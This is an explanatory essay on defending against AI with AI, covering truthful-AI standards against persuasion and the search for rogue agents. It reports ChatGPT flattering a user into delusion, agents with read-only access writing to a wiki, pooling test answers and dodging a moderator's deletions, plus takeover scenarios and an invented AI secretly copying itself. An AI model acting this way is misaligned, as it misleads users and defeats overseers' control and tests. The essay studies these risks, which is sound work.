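# Using AI to defend against other AI: truthful AI against persuasion, and the search for rogue agents

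## What it means to defend against one AI with another

Defending against one AI with another means using an AI system that people have reason to trust, in order to protect them or their computers from AI systems they have no reason to trust. Most proposals of this kind aim either to help people recognise falsehood and manipulation produced by AI systems, or to find AI programs that operate without permission and help remove them. People have already tried both in rough, improvised ways.

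In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. The conversation went on for about three weeks and more than a million words, Fortune (2025) reported, and by the end Brooks believed he had discovered a new mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States. He had questioned ChatGPT more than 50 times, according to CTV News, and each time it reassured him. Then he took the claims to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually answered that none of this was possible, and he stopped believing them. Brooks tells the story in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

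The other case is from September 2026. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors documented about 18,000 posts that AI programs, apparently OpenAI's, had left on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, fed the data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same signs, such as the odd names the programs used and the phrases they repeated. Within a few hours he was sharing further sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

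Both stories are weaker evidence than they may first appear. Brooks had already begun to doubt when no authority replied to him, and Gemini has not been shown to protect users reliably. Members of the support group he helped to found report unsettling encounters with Gemini too, and a study described by 404 Media found Gemini and xAI's Grok the riskiest of the chatbots it tested on conversations with a person showing signs of delusion. It may have mattered more that the conversation with Gemini was new and did not follow three weeks of flattery. As for the websites, most of the volunteers' finds amount to a handful of posts, and much of the material has not been independently confirmed. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) also noted that the behaviour fell short of hacking.

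### Models, agents and two sources of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into useful outputs, such as forecasts, image labels or new text. Most models today learn to do this from data instead of following rules written by hand. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which largely determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

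A model is unusually hard to contain because it can be copied. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers, where they might still be stolen. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, compares such a theft with stealing centrifuges or uranium ore. A uranium thief cannot make more uranium, but someone who steals a model can spread copies across the internet. Running a copy may not cost much. The paper put the price of hardware for an open model the size of GPT-3, a leading system of 2020, at under $20 an hour. Once a copy is on someone else's machine, its developer can no longer correct it.

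A model that only answers questions can do harm only through what people read and believe. An AI agent can also do harm through its actions, because it is a model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps of a task by itself. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes relatively little human intervention during the task in its definition. Bengio and colleagues list creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples of what agents can do. The programs on the German wiki were agents in this sense. Their task was to look things up online under time pressure. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to use that access to write.

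Harm from either kind of system can start with a person or with the system itself. Misuse means that a person uses an AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters to pensioners. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. If the published account is right, the wiki is an example of misalignment, because the agents were pooling answers to tests that each should have done alone.

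Brooks's case is less clear-cut, because nobody seems to have set out to deceive him. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* had described how someone could be misled without a deceiver, since a developer who trains a model on naive customer feedback will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces what they already believe. *Artificial Influence* drops the requirement of intent from its definition of persuasion by AI for much the same reason.

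An outsider often cannot tell whether a criminal or a faulty model is behind the harm. The volunteers who searched for further sites could read the agents' posts, but in most cases they could not find out who was running the agents. A defender often doesn't need to know the source to recognize the harm, because a false claim about encryption is false whether a swindler or a badly trained model produced it, and a program that shouldn't be on a hospital's server shouldn't be there in either case. The source matters when someone has to decide how to respond, because a criminal should be reported to the police and a faulty model to its developer.

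A defending AI is an AI system used to protect people or computers from other AI systems. It doesn't have to be a chatbot or even a very general system. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) cites tools that have been in use for years. Banks run models that flag fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, and email providers run similar models to catch phishing, the deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords. These models learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Proposals for defending AI would apply the same approach to less orderly data, such as a long conversation or the traces an agent leaves across many websites.

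### Leaving the dangerous system as it is

Bengio and colleagues define defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks posed by another technology "without modifying that technology". Retraining ChatGPT to flatter less would make it safer, but falls outside this definition because OpenAI would be modifying the risky system itself. The second chatbot Brooks opened to check ChatGPT fits the definition, since it changed his exposure to ChatGPT and left the system unmodified.

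Ben Garfinkel made a similar distinction in his May 2023 talk *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, which sorted the possible responses into safety knowledge, defences and constraints. Roughly, safety knowledge is knowing how to build a system that behaves, constraints limit what people may build or use, and defences reduce the harm from whatever gets built anyway. Nouri's scheme for American policy is divided in much the same way, with export controls on chips and developers' safeguards as the existing pillars and defensive AI as the missing one. He argues for adding defensive AI because the other two depend on someone being able to enforce them, and nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer.

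This separation is less clear in practice, though. A defending AI must itself be reliable, and its developers face the same problem in making it reliable as they do with every other model. *Risks from AI persuasion* acknowledges this, and says it is highly likely that protection against manipulative systems will require progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Defence therefore helps if some developers succeed in building trustworthy AI while others fail or do not try, but it cannot make up for a general failure to build it.

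Defensive AI also differs from earlier defences, which rely on people alone. Against persuasion, these include bans, labels, liability for false statements, and lessons in critical thinking. *Artificial Influence* reviews the legal defences and finds gaps in all of them. A ban on persuasive AI would have to cover a very large part of all AI, since almost anything can persuade somebody. Labelling machine-written text helps only so far, because people can be swayed by text they know a machine wrote. Under advertising law, the US Federal Trade Commission ignores boasts like "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them, but customers may not discount the same words from an assistant they have trusted for months.

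The main human defences against unauthorised agents are moderation and investigation. On the German wiki, one moderator faced a large number of agents that could run around the clock. The moderator noticed the strange pages and began deleting them in alphabetical order. One agent noticed the order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that it would survive longer.

Human defences are still necessary. Brooks credits his recovery to other people, most of all the members of the support group. A detector of rogue agents (AI agents acting outside the permission and control of the people responsible for them) helps only if someone with authority over the machine acts on its alarm.

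### Protecting beliefs and protecting computers

Whether the task is checking a chatbot's claims or searching obscure websites for AI agents, a person relies on a trusted AI to notice something they would miss. Brooks had not finished high school and could not check the mathematics. Nobody was watching for AI agents on a wiki that had been edited 20 times in the previous decade, and no team of volunteers could read every site like it.

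This dependence is also the weak point of both tasks. If people could easily verify what the defending AI reports, they would hardly need it. *Artificial Influence* predicts that as AI grows more powerful, people will find its statements harder to verify and may have to trust other AI systems to judge them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists as an open research problem whether AI systems that oversee the safety of other AI systems can be safe enough.

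The tasks also overlap because a rogue agent may have to deceive people to keep operating. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists to study how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One of their three priorities applies lie detection to computer security by comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does, in order to catch plausible excuses that hide the extent of its activity.

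Still, the two tasks differ so much that success at one is little evidence of success at the other. An assistant that protects beliefs works for a person who asked for help and is free to ignore it. It can offer facts and reasons, but if it uses pressure or selective quotation, even to lead the user to the right answer, it is manipulating them too. It also has to work where people disagree about what is true. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful attempt to ensure truthfulness will struggle to avoid locking in the biases and assumptions of the present. Brooks's question was easy in this respect because nobody competent thought his formulas could do what he believed, whereas competent people disagree about most political and moral questions.

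Protecting computers and institutions depends on a more definite question, whether an agent has permission to be where it is and do what it does. In principle that question has a factual answer, and often there is a record of it, but the record can be hard to access. Bollinger and colleagues found that many of the most revealing traces, such as AI companies' internal logs, are closed to outsiders. They conclude that investigators using only open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Mistakes also have different consequences. A user can ignore a bad correction from an assistant, but a false alarm about an agent may lead someone to shut down a program that a business relies on.

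The two defenses also differ in who might pay for them. People might buy an assistant that protects them from being fooled, because they benefit directly. The search for rogue agents benefits everyone a little and has no obvious customer, which is perhaps why volunteers on a Discord chat server did so much of it in September 2026. Bollinger and colleagues say steady funding from outside the AI industry would help most.

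### Where the idea came from

The proposals for the two tasks began separately. In 2021 Owain Evans and colleagues published *Truthful AI*, a plan for developing and governing AI systems that do not lie. The same year, *Risks from AI persuasion* proposed systems that could tell manipulative content from informative content at scale, so that people could filter what they read. In December 2022 Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* made the broader case for deploying safe AI to limit the damage from unsafe AI. In 2023 *Artificial Influence* connected the truthfulness work to defence, suggesting that an AI trained to spot deceptive language could warn a reader about text from another AI. By 2025 Nouri was treating disinformation and computer intrusion as problems for one family of defensive systems. Early in 2026, though, Bengio and colleagues judged that many measures for making society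 more resilient to AI were at an early stage or lacked systematic evaluation. In a paper dated 23 June 2026, the day after the agents on the German wiki stopped their almost daily posting, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not test their methods on real cases of lost control because nobody had confirmed any.

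## The argument for defending with AI, premise by premise

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what an imaginary company called Magma should do. Within a year, Magma could build AI able to do most of the work of science and technology by itself, and it has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar.

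If Magma deploys its system, the system may be misaligned and cause a catastrophe, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy something just as dangerous or worse, which he calls inaction risk. Refusing to build the technology therefore doesn't make the world safe. If Magma can build a system that is powerful and reasonably safe, it can use that system to reduce the danger from other developers' systems.

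Karnofsky describes several ways safe AI could defend against dangerous AI. Safe systems could find and patch security flaws before dangerous ones exploit them. Magma could give companies and governments tools that watch for dangerous acts by AI systems or the people using them. And a dangerous system trying to gain money or influence would have to compete with safe systems of similar ability, which would make it less likely to succeed and so less likely to try. He presents these defenses mainly as a way to gain time, perhaps over many rounds, while Magma builds more advanced systems that are still safe. He expects safe AI to help more decisively by doing alignment research, or by helping governments agree on limits and enforce them.

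Karnofsky did not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs at least these five premises:

1. Someone will deploy dangerous AI, even if careful developers do not.
2. People without AI are too few and too slow to contain it.
3. Trustworthy AI of similar strength will exist in time.
4. The safe systems and their backers will hold more resources in total than the dangerous ones.
5. The tasks of defence do not hopelessly favour the attacker.

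If all five premises are true, deploying safe AI should lower the overall danger, as long as the deployment doesn't create more danger than it removes.

### Someone will deploy dangerous AI

Karnofsky himself gives reasons to doubt this. Only a few companies led the field in 2022, and he thought there was a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. Training might also produce well-behaved systems by default, and developers could then find and correct the remaining faults by ordinary testing.

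This hope depends on every developer being careful, and a single careless one is enough to make the premise true. Good alignment at every company wouldn't be enough either, because some owners may want their AI to take power. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and Sammy Martin (2025) expect takeover attempts even from systems that do exactly what their owners intend, because some writers already defend rule by AI as better than human government, or as unavoidable.

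A mild version of the premise has already come true, since the agents on the German wiki apparently came from one of the world's leading developers.

### People without AI are too few and too slow

Some useful defences need no AI. Otto and Martin give the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a dangerous virus. They also doubt that AI safety researchers have much to add to fields like computer security, where specialists will adopt AI tools anyway if they find them helpful.

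The best evidence for the premise also comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives partner companies and security researchers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In six months Anthropic's own scans found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and its staff managed to review only about 6,000 of them.

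An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws, and would not need to write a careful report on each before trying to exploit it. Defenders working without AI would fall behind. But even with AI, people are still the slowest part of the defence, and Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

### Trustworthy AI of similar strength will exist in time

The best-known dispute over AI defences is about this premise. It began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, the developers race ahead without solving alignment, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and kills almost everyone.

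Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker in this story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He points out that medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters. He roughly guesses that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

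Buterin argues that a high chance of its attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that humanity would win such a war cleanly. Even deterrence depends on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and they can't all be puppets of Consensus-1. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

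Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes much of this. He agrees that a friendly AI and the company behind it could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough, but he objects that there would be no friendly AI to do it. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, and he imagines the leading companies absorbing or squashing their competitors in 2028. He thinks even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that.

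In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson thought that a six-month lag would matter little, since building physical infrastructure takes years. Abram Demski, who works on alignment, worried that if all the best AIs belong to one coalition, they could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. Davidson suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences and checking whether the AIs' own list leaves out any good ones. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on which omissions were suspicious.

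Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic in a world where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and Kokotajlo's scenario describes such a world. They differ mainly on how likely that world is, and both rely on judgement for that. Davidson took Buterin's view as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into a single project. A merger might end a dangerous race, but it would also remove the rival AI that the defence depends on.

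Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, made a simpler objection in the same discussion. If defensive AI always keeps up, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? Allan Brooks's case partly supports him. Brooks turned to a second chatbot only after three weeks, so even when trustworthy AI exists in time, it may not reach the person who needs it.

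### The safe side will hold more resources

Karnofsky requires the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be "at least as powerful (in aggregate)" as the less safe ones. He calls this a moving target, because both sides keep improving. Most customers would presumably rather pay for AI they can trust, so safe systems will plausibly run on most of the world's computers.

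Total computing power can be a misleading measure, though. Kokotajlo looks at the most powerful AI at any given time, and thinks it may be tolerable for weaker AIs to be misaligned but not for the strongest. If skill matters more than numbers, a thousand weaker models could use far more computing power than one stronger model and still miss what it was doing.

Otto and Martin also doubt that economic competition would hold a dangerous AI back. Law-abiding AIs can compete only in legal business, so a dangerous AI could still turn to theft, blackmail and stolen computing power. It also may not need much money to take over.

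The law limits defenders in other ways too. Otto and Martin compare a defending AI with five existing kinds of organisation. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but may do little outside them. The police can stop an offender, but only after a crime and on their own territory. If an AI could gain power by manipulation alone, without breaking any law, the police would have no grounds to stop it. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. An AI that took over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution permits, but citizens might not accept its authority.

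In return for obeying the law, defenders may get money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which are harder for criminals to get. The legal restrictions also apply mostly to acting against somebody else's AI, since a company needs no warrant to fix its own software. Buterin prefers this kind of protective work. He wants to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where people have the choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

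### The attacker needs only one opening

Armour has its own weakness, which Otto and Martin call the many-to-one problem. The defender must secure many points, but the attacker needs to get through only one.

Suppose that 1,000 computer systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of containing an open flaw. The chance that none of them has one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

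If AI cuts the flaw rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance of at least one opening among 1,000 systems falls to 1 − 0.9999^1000, about 9.5%. But the chance depends almost entirely on the flaw rate multiplied by the number of systems, so with ten times as many systems it rises back to 63%.

| Chance of an open flaw in each system | 100 systems | 1,000 systems | 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
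| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Many real systems run the same software, so their flaws are not independent. If all 1,000 shared every flaw, the chance of an opening would be only 0.1%, but an attacker who found it could enter all of them. A rogue agent can face the same arithmetic as a defender, because it has to avoid leaving a trace anywhere to stay hidden.

An opening in one defence need not lead to disaster if another defence is behind it. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. Otto and Martin illustrate the idea with an invented logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly copies parts of itself onto other machines. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and human operators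 cut it off. The story shows how layers could work, but it isn't evidence that they would, because Otto and Martin decided which alarms went off.

Layers are also of little use if success in a single field, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, because strong defences in other fields would not prevent it. Otto and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present and computer security as moderately doing so, though they call these ratings speculative.

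Buterin thinks that computer security will end up strongly favouring the defender. He reasons that an excellent bug-finder would be a disaster if only attackers had it, but that once everyone has one, developers will use it to find and remove flaws before release. He expects some flaws to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to specify or because nobody bothers to secure unimportant programs, but not in the software that keeps people alive. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in the field.

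### Finding flaws and fixing them

The share of time a system is open to attack is roughly the rate at which new flaws appear multiplied by how long each one stays open. A tenfold cut in the flaw rate therefore requires fewer new flaws, faster repairs, or both. An AI that checks code before release can lower the rate of new flaws. For software already in use, finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it and users install the repair.

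This tends to be slow. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that flaws attackers are already exploiting take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If 87 days were typical, a system could stay at a 0.1% chance of being open only if it acquired such a flaw about once every 240 years. So the 0.1% in the calculation is probably too favorable to the defender.

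Attackers move faster. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, exploitation began within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so attackers are apparently this quick mostly without it. Announcing a flaw can therefore increase the danger for a while to everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

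The public record of Project Glasswing shows the same gap between finding and fixing flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, reported 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, the findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the fixes by 15. Anthropic had so far listed only 7,349 of the findings on its public ledger, which Poireault (2026) broke down in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276, of which the 217 fixes made up about 4%. The software's maintainers had received another 4,866 but not yet fixed them.

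The ledger probably understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger. More than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared after early September, so many maintainers may have had little time to fix them.

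Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Checking a mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

The obvious remedy is to have AI write the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the repairs blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often blocked only some of the ways, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases from a study that began in May 2026 are weak evidence about simpler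 flaws or later models, but they suggest that skilled engineers, who were already in short supply, still had to check the work.

Defenders may not need to fix every flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports that, in Microsoft's data, real attacks concentrate on a small subset of high-impact flaws. If AI helps defenders identify those flaws and repair them first, it could greatly reduce the danger even while most of the backlog remains. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, perhaps because the repairs came in time or because attackers had little use for the flaws.

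None of these figures measures the chance that a given system is open to attack, so they can't rule out a tenfold cut in that chance. But they make such a cut unlikely so far for software already in use. AI has made flaws much quicker to find, but people still have to check the reports, write or approve the repairs, and install them.

### Safer tools and riskier deployment

Even if all five premises are true, people may take more risks once they feel better protected. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how alignment work can backfire in this way. One of its examples is the "dangerous valley", in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

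Suppose a company would earn $10 million by deploying a system, and that an accident would cost $1 billion, of which the company would pay a tenth. If the chance of an accident is 20%, the company's expected loss from an accident is $20 million, more than it would earn, so it doesn't deploy the system. Safety work then lowers the chance to 5%. The company's expected loss falls to $5 million, less than it would earn, so it deploys the system, and society's expected loss from an accident rises from zero to $50 million. If the company's earnings are the only benefit, deployment is worthwhile for society only when the chance of an accident is below 1%.

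Defensive AI could lead a company into this valley. A developer may decide that its own model is the safe one the world needs for protection, and deploy it too early. Or it may deploy a risky model because it expects other people's defences to catch any problems. Guest and colleagues also warn about a false sense of security, and about AI that faithfully serves an owner with bad intentions. A program that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

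Guest and colleagues still think that alignment work is very beneficial overall and that these problems are manageable. They recommend outside auditors, strong protection for model weights, and ways to withdraw a deployed system that turns out to be unsafe. Audits would matter a great deal to Magma, whose whole plan depends on knowing whether it can trust its own AI. They also suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a particular deployment. In the example, the regulator would weigh the full $50 million rather than just the $5 million that the company considers.

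## What counts as a truthful AI

Before auditors can certify an AI as a protection against falsehood, someone has to decide what it must get right. The standard can't be that the AI is never wrong, because no system could meet it. An AI can also mislead people without stating anything false.

### Truthful, honest and calibrated

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

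- An AI is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- An AI is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing.
- An AI is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

Here, saying that an AI "believes" a claim means only that it represents the claim as true in a way that helps predict its behaviour. An AI that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it believes everything it states and everything it believes is true. A silent AI with no beliefs would be honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also have to check that the AI answers questions.

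An AI can be honest and still untruthful. Suppose a shop trains an AI to sell sun hats that block only UVB, one part of ultraviolet light. The training rewards sales and penalises any statement that the AI does not represent as true. Customers buy more hats when told the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, so the AI does best in training if it comes to represent that false claim as true. It then misleads every customer without being dishonest. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion, and it is one of their main reasons for not relying on honesty alone.

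Now suppose a rival shop gets hold of the deluded AI and instructs it to criticize the hats. The AI tells customers that the hats block only UVB. The statement is dishonest because the AI believes it is false, but it is true. An AI could hardly keep making true but dishonest statements across many subjects, because saying the opposite of what it believes makes it right only where it was mistaken. A fully truthful AI is therefore almost certain to be honest as well.

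Truthfulness is also easier to check, because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without working out what the AI believes. But an AI can't be right about everything, and evaluators don't know every truth. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood, whatever the AI's reason for making it, if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI of its time could feasibly have recognised this.

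One way to judge negligence is to compare a claim with other AI systems' answers in the same situation. If nearly all other sales AIs would describe the hats more accurately, or admit they didn't know, the claim was negligent. ChatGPT's assurances to Allan Brooks would probably fail this test, since Gemini eventually contradicted them. The method fails when every AI in a trade has the same incentive to exaggerate. In that case, evaluators could score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, train their own AI systems to do the same, and call a statement negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold.

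Averaging such scores would let many half-truths outweigh a flat lie. One remedy is to count each statement as (1 − accuracy)^a, where raising a puts relatively more weight on the worst falsehoods. If a is 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count for 5 in total, and one lie with an accuracy of 0 counts for 1. If a is 4, the half-truths count for about 0.6 in total, and the lie still counts for 1.

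An AI is calibrated if about 90% of the claims it says are 90% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose an AI says it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 claims, and only 700 are true. Perhaps no single claim was negligent, but a user who relied on the 90% figure would be wrong three times as often as expected. Calibration alone isn't very useful either. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, an AI that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

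### How true sentences can mislead

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. Every report may be true, and the channel never claims that the group is unusually criminal, but viewers come to believe it is. If the group makes up a tenth of the population and commits a tenth of the crimes, that belief is false. An AI could mislead each reader separately in the same way, by picking the true stories most likely to sway that person.

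Evans and colleagues hope that users can guard against this by asking follow-up questions. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, and an AI that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to say yes. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient. People can't question an advertisement or a campaign message. A capable AI might also win so much trust that users never think to ask, or find an answer that misleads them without being clearly false.

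Two other definitions cover misleading truths directly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies persuasion by its means. It calls an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It calls the output manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

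The news channel's selection is manipulative in this sense because it misrepresents who commits crimes. But manipulation needn't create a false belief. For example, someone can play on another person's feelings to get them to act. Rational persuasion can also do harm, as when someone gives a parent excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

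Tarsney instead judges a statement by its effect on the listener, regardless of the speaker's intentions or whether the statement is literally true. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices.

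Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the group commits more than its share of crime, and would put the chance at 10% after seeing all the evidence. If the channel's reports raise her estimate to 70%, they widen the gap between her estimate and the informed one from 20 percentage points to 60, so they are deceptive. A statement can also deceive by moving someone too far in the right direction. If a man would settle on 70% after seeing all the evidence, an article that moves him from 60% to 95% widens the gap from 10 points to 25. A defending AI could easily make this mistake by overstating its corrections.

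Tarsney measures beliefs against the person's own informed judgement because he doesn't want AI systems to treat people like children. If the standard were what the evidence supports, an AI might hide a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

This standard is awkward because people can reason badly even with all the information in front of them. If a man would still believe the Earth is flat after reading everything, a sound argument that it is round counts as deceptive when addressed to him. Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, because he wants a standard that researchers can test by giving real people the evidence and time to consider it. Even so, he estimates that testing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so AI systems would have to do much of the checking.

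### Politics, philosophy and people who want to be persuaded

Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, and neither side is making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could treat an unqualified claim either way as negligent, but allow an AI to lean to one side if it says that many people read the evidence differently. The AI could also report surveys of economists and summarise their arguments, which evaluators can check more easily. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This lets an AI challenge a mistaken consensus. But a skilled persuader may convince people despite a caveat, so the standard might also require the AI to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with that view.

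The other two definitions are hard to apply to politics. Two voters could read everything about the minimum wage and still endorse different conclusions, so by Tarsney's definition the same article could deceive one and help the other. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends more on the argument than on the reader, but somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and which reasons are sound, and people often disagree about both in politics.

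Truthfulness is harder still to judge on moral and philosophical questions. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that it is easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain correctly, because anyone can say whether they were persuaded but only an expert can check the explanation. A commenter on the essay wrote that this difference in difficulty is probably greatest in philosophy, where we have little idea what makes an explanation correct. An AI trained on people's approval could therefore become very good at sounding wise about whether it is wrong to eat animals, and no expert could settle whether its answer was right.

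Evaluators could still catch some faults. An AI that misreports what Kant wrote states a falsehood, and one that claims certainty about the ethics of eating meat is overconfident. If an AI uses "harm" in one sense at the start of an argument and in another at the end, its reasoning is unsound even if the conclusion is right. Developers could train an AI to spot such tricks in arguments about questions with known answers and then use it on philosophical arguments, though it might miss tricks that work only in philosophy.

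Some people want an AI to persuade them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many customers seek persuasion from coaching and weight-loss services. They describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames a client about their body. The shaming is manipulative under their definition, which makes no exception for a client who signed up for it. They allow, however, that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

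Under Tarsney's definition, the shaming may not be manipulative if the client would endorse exercising more after full reflection. Exaggerating the health benefits would still be deceptive, even if it led to the same choice. Under either definition, an AI could agree to remind a user every morning of her own good reasons for going to the gym, but it couldn't make up stronger reasons to persuade her.

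### Who decides what is true

Evans and colleagues propose certification bodies to test AI systems before release and adjudication bodies to rule on complaints about particular statements after release. An industry could set up these bodies itself, or a government could require them.

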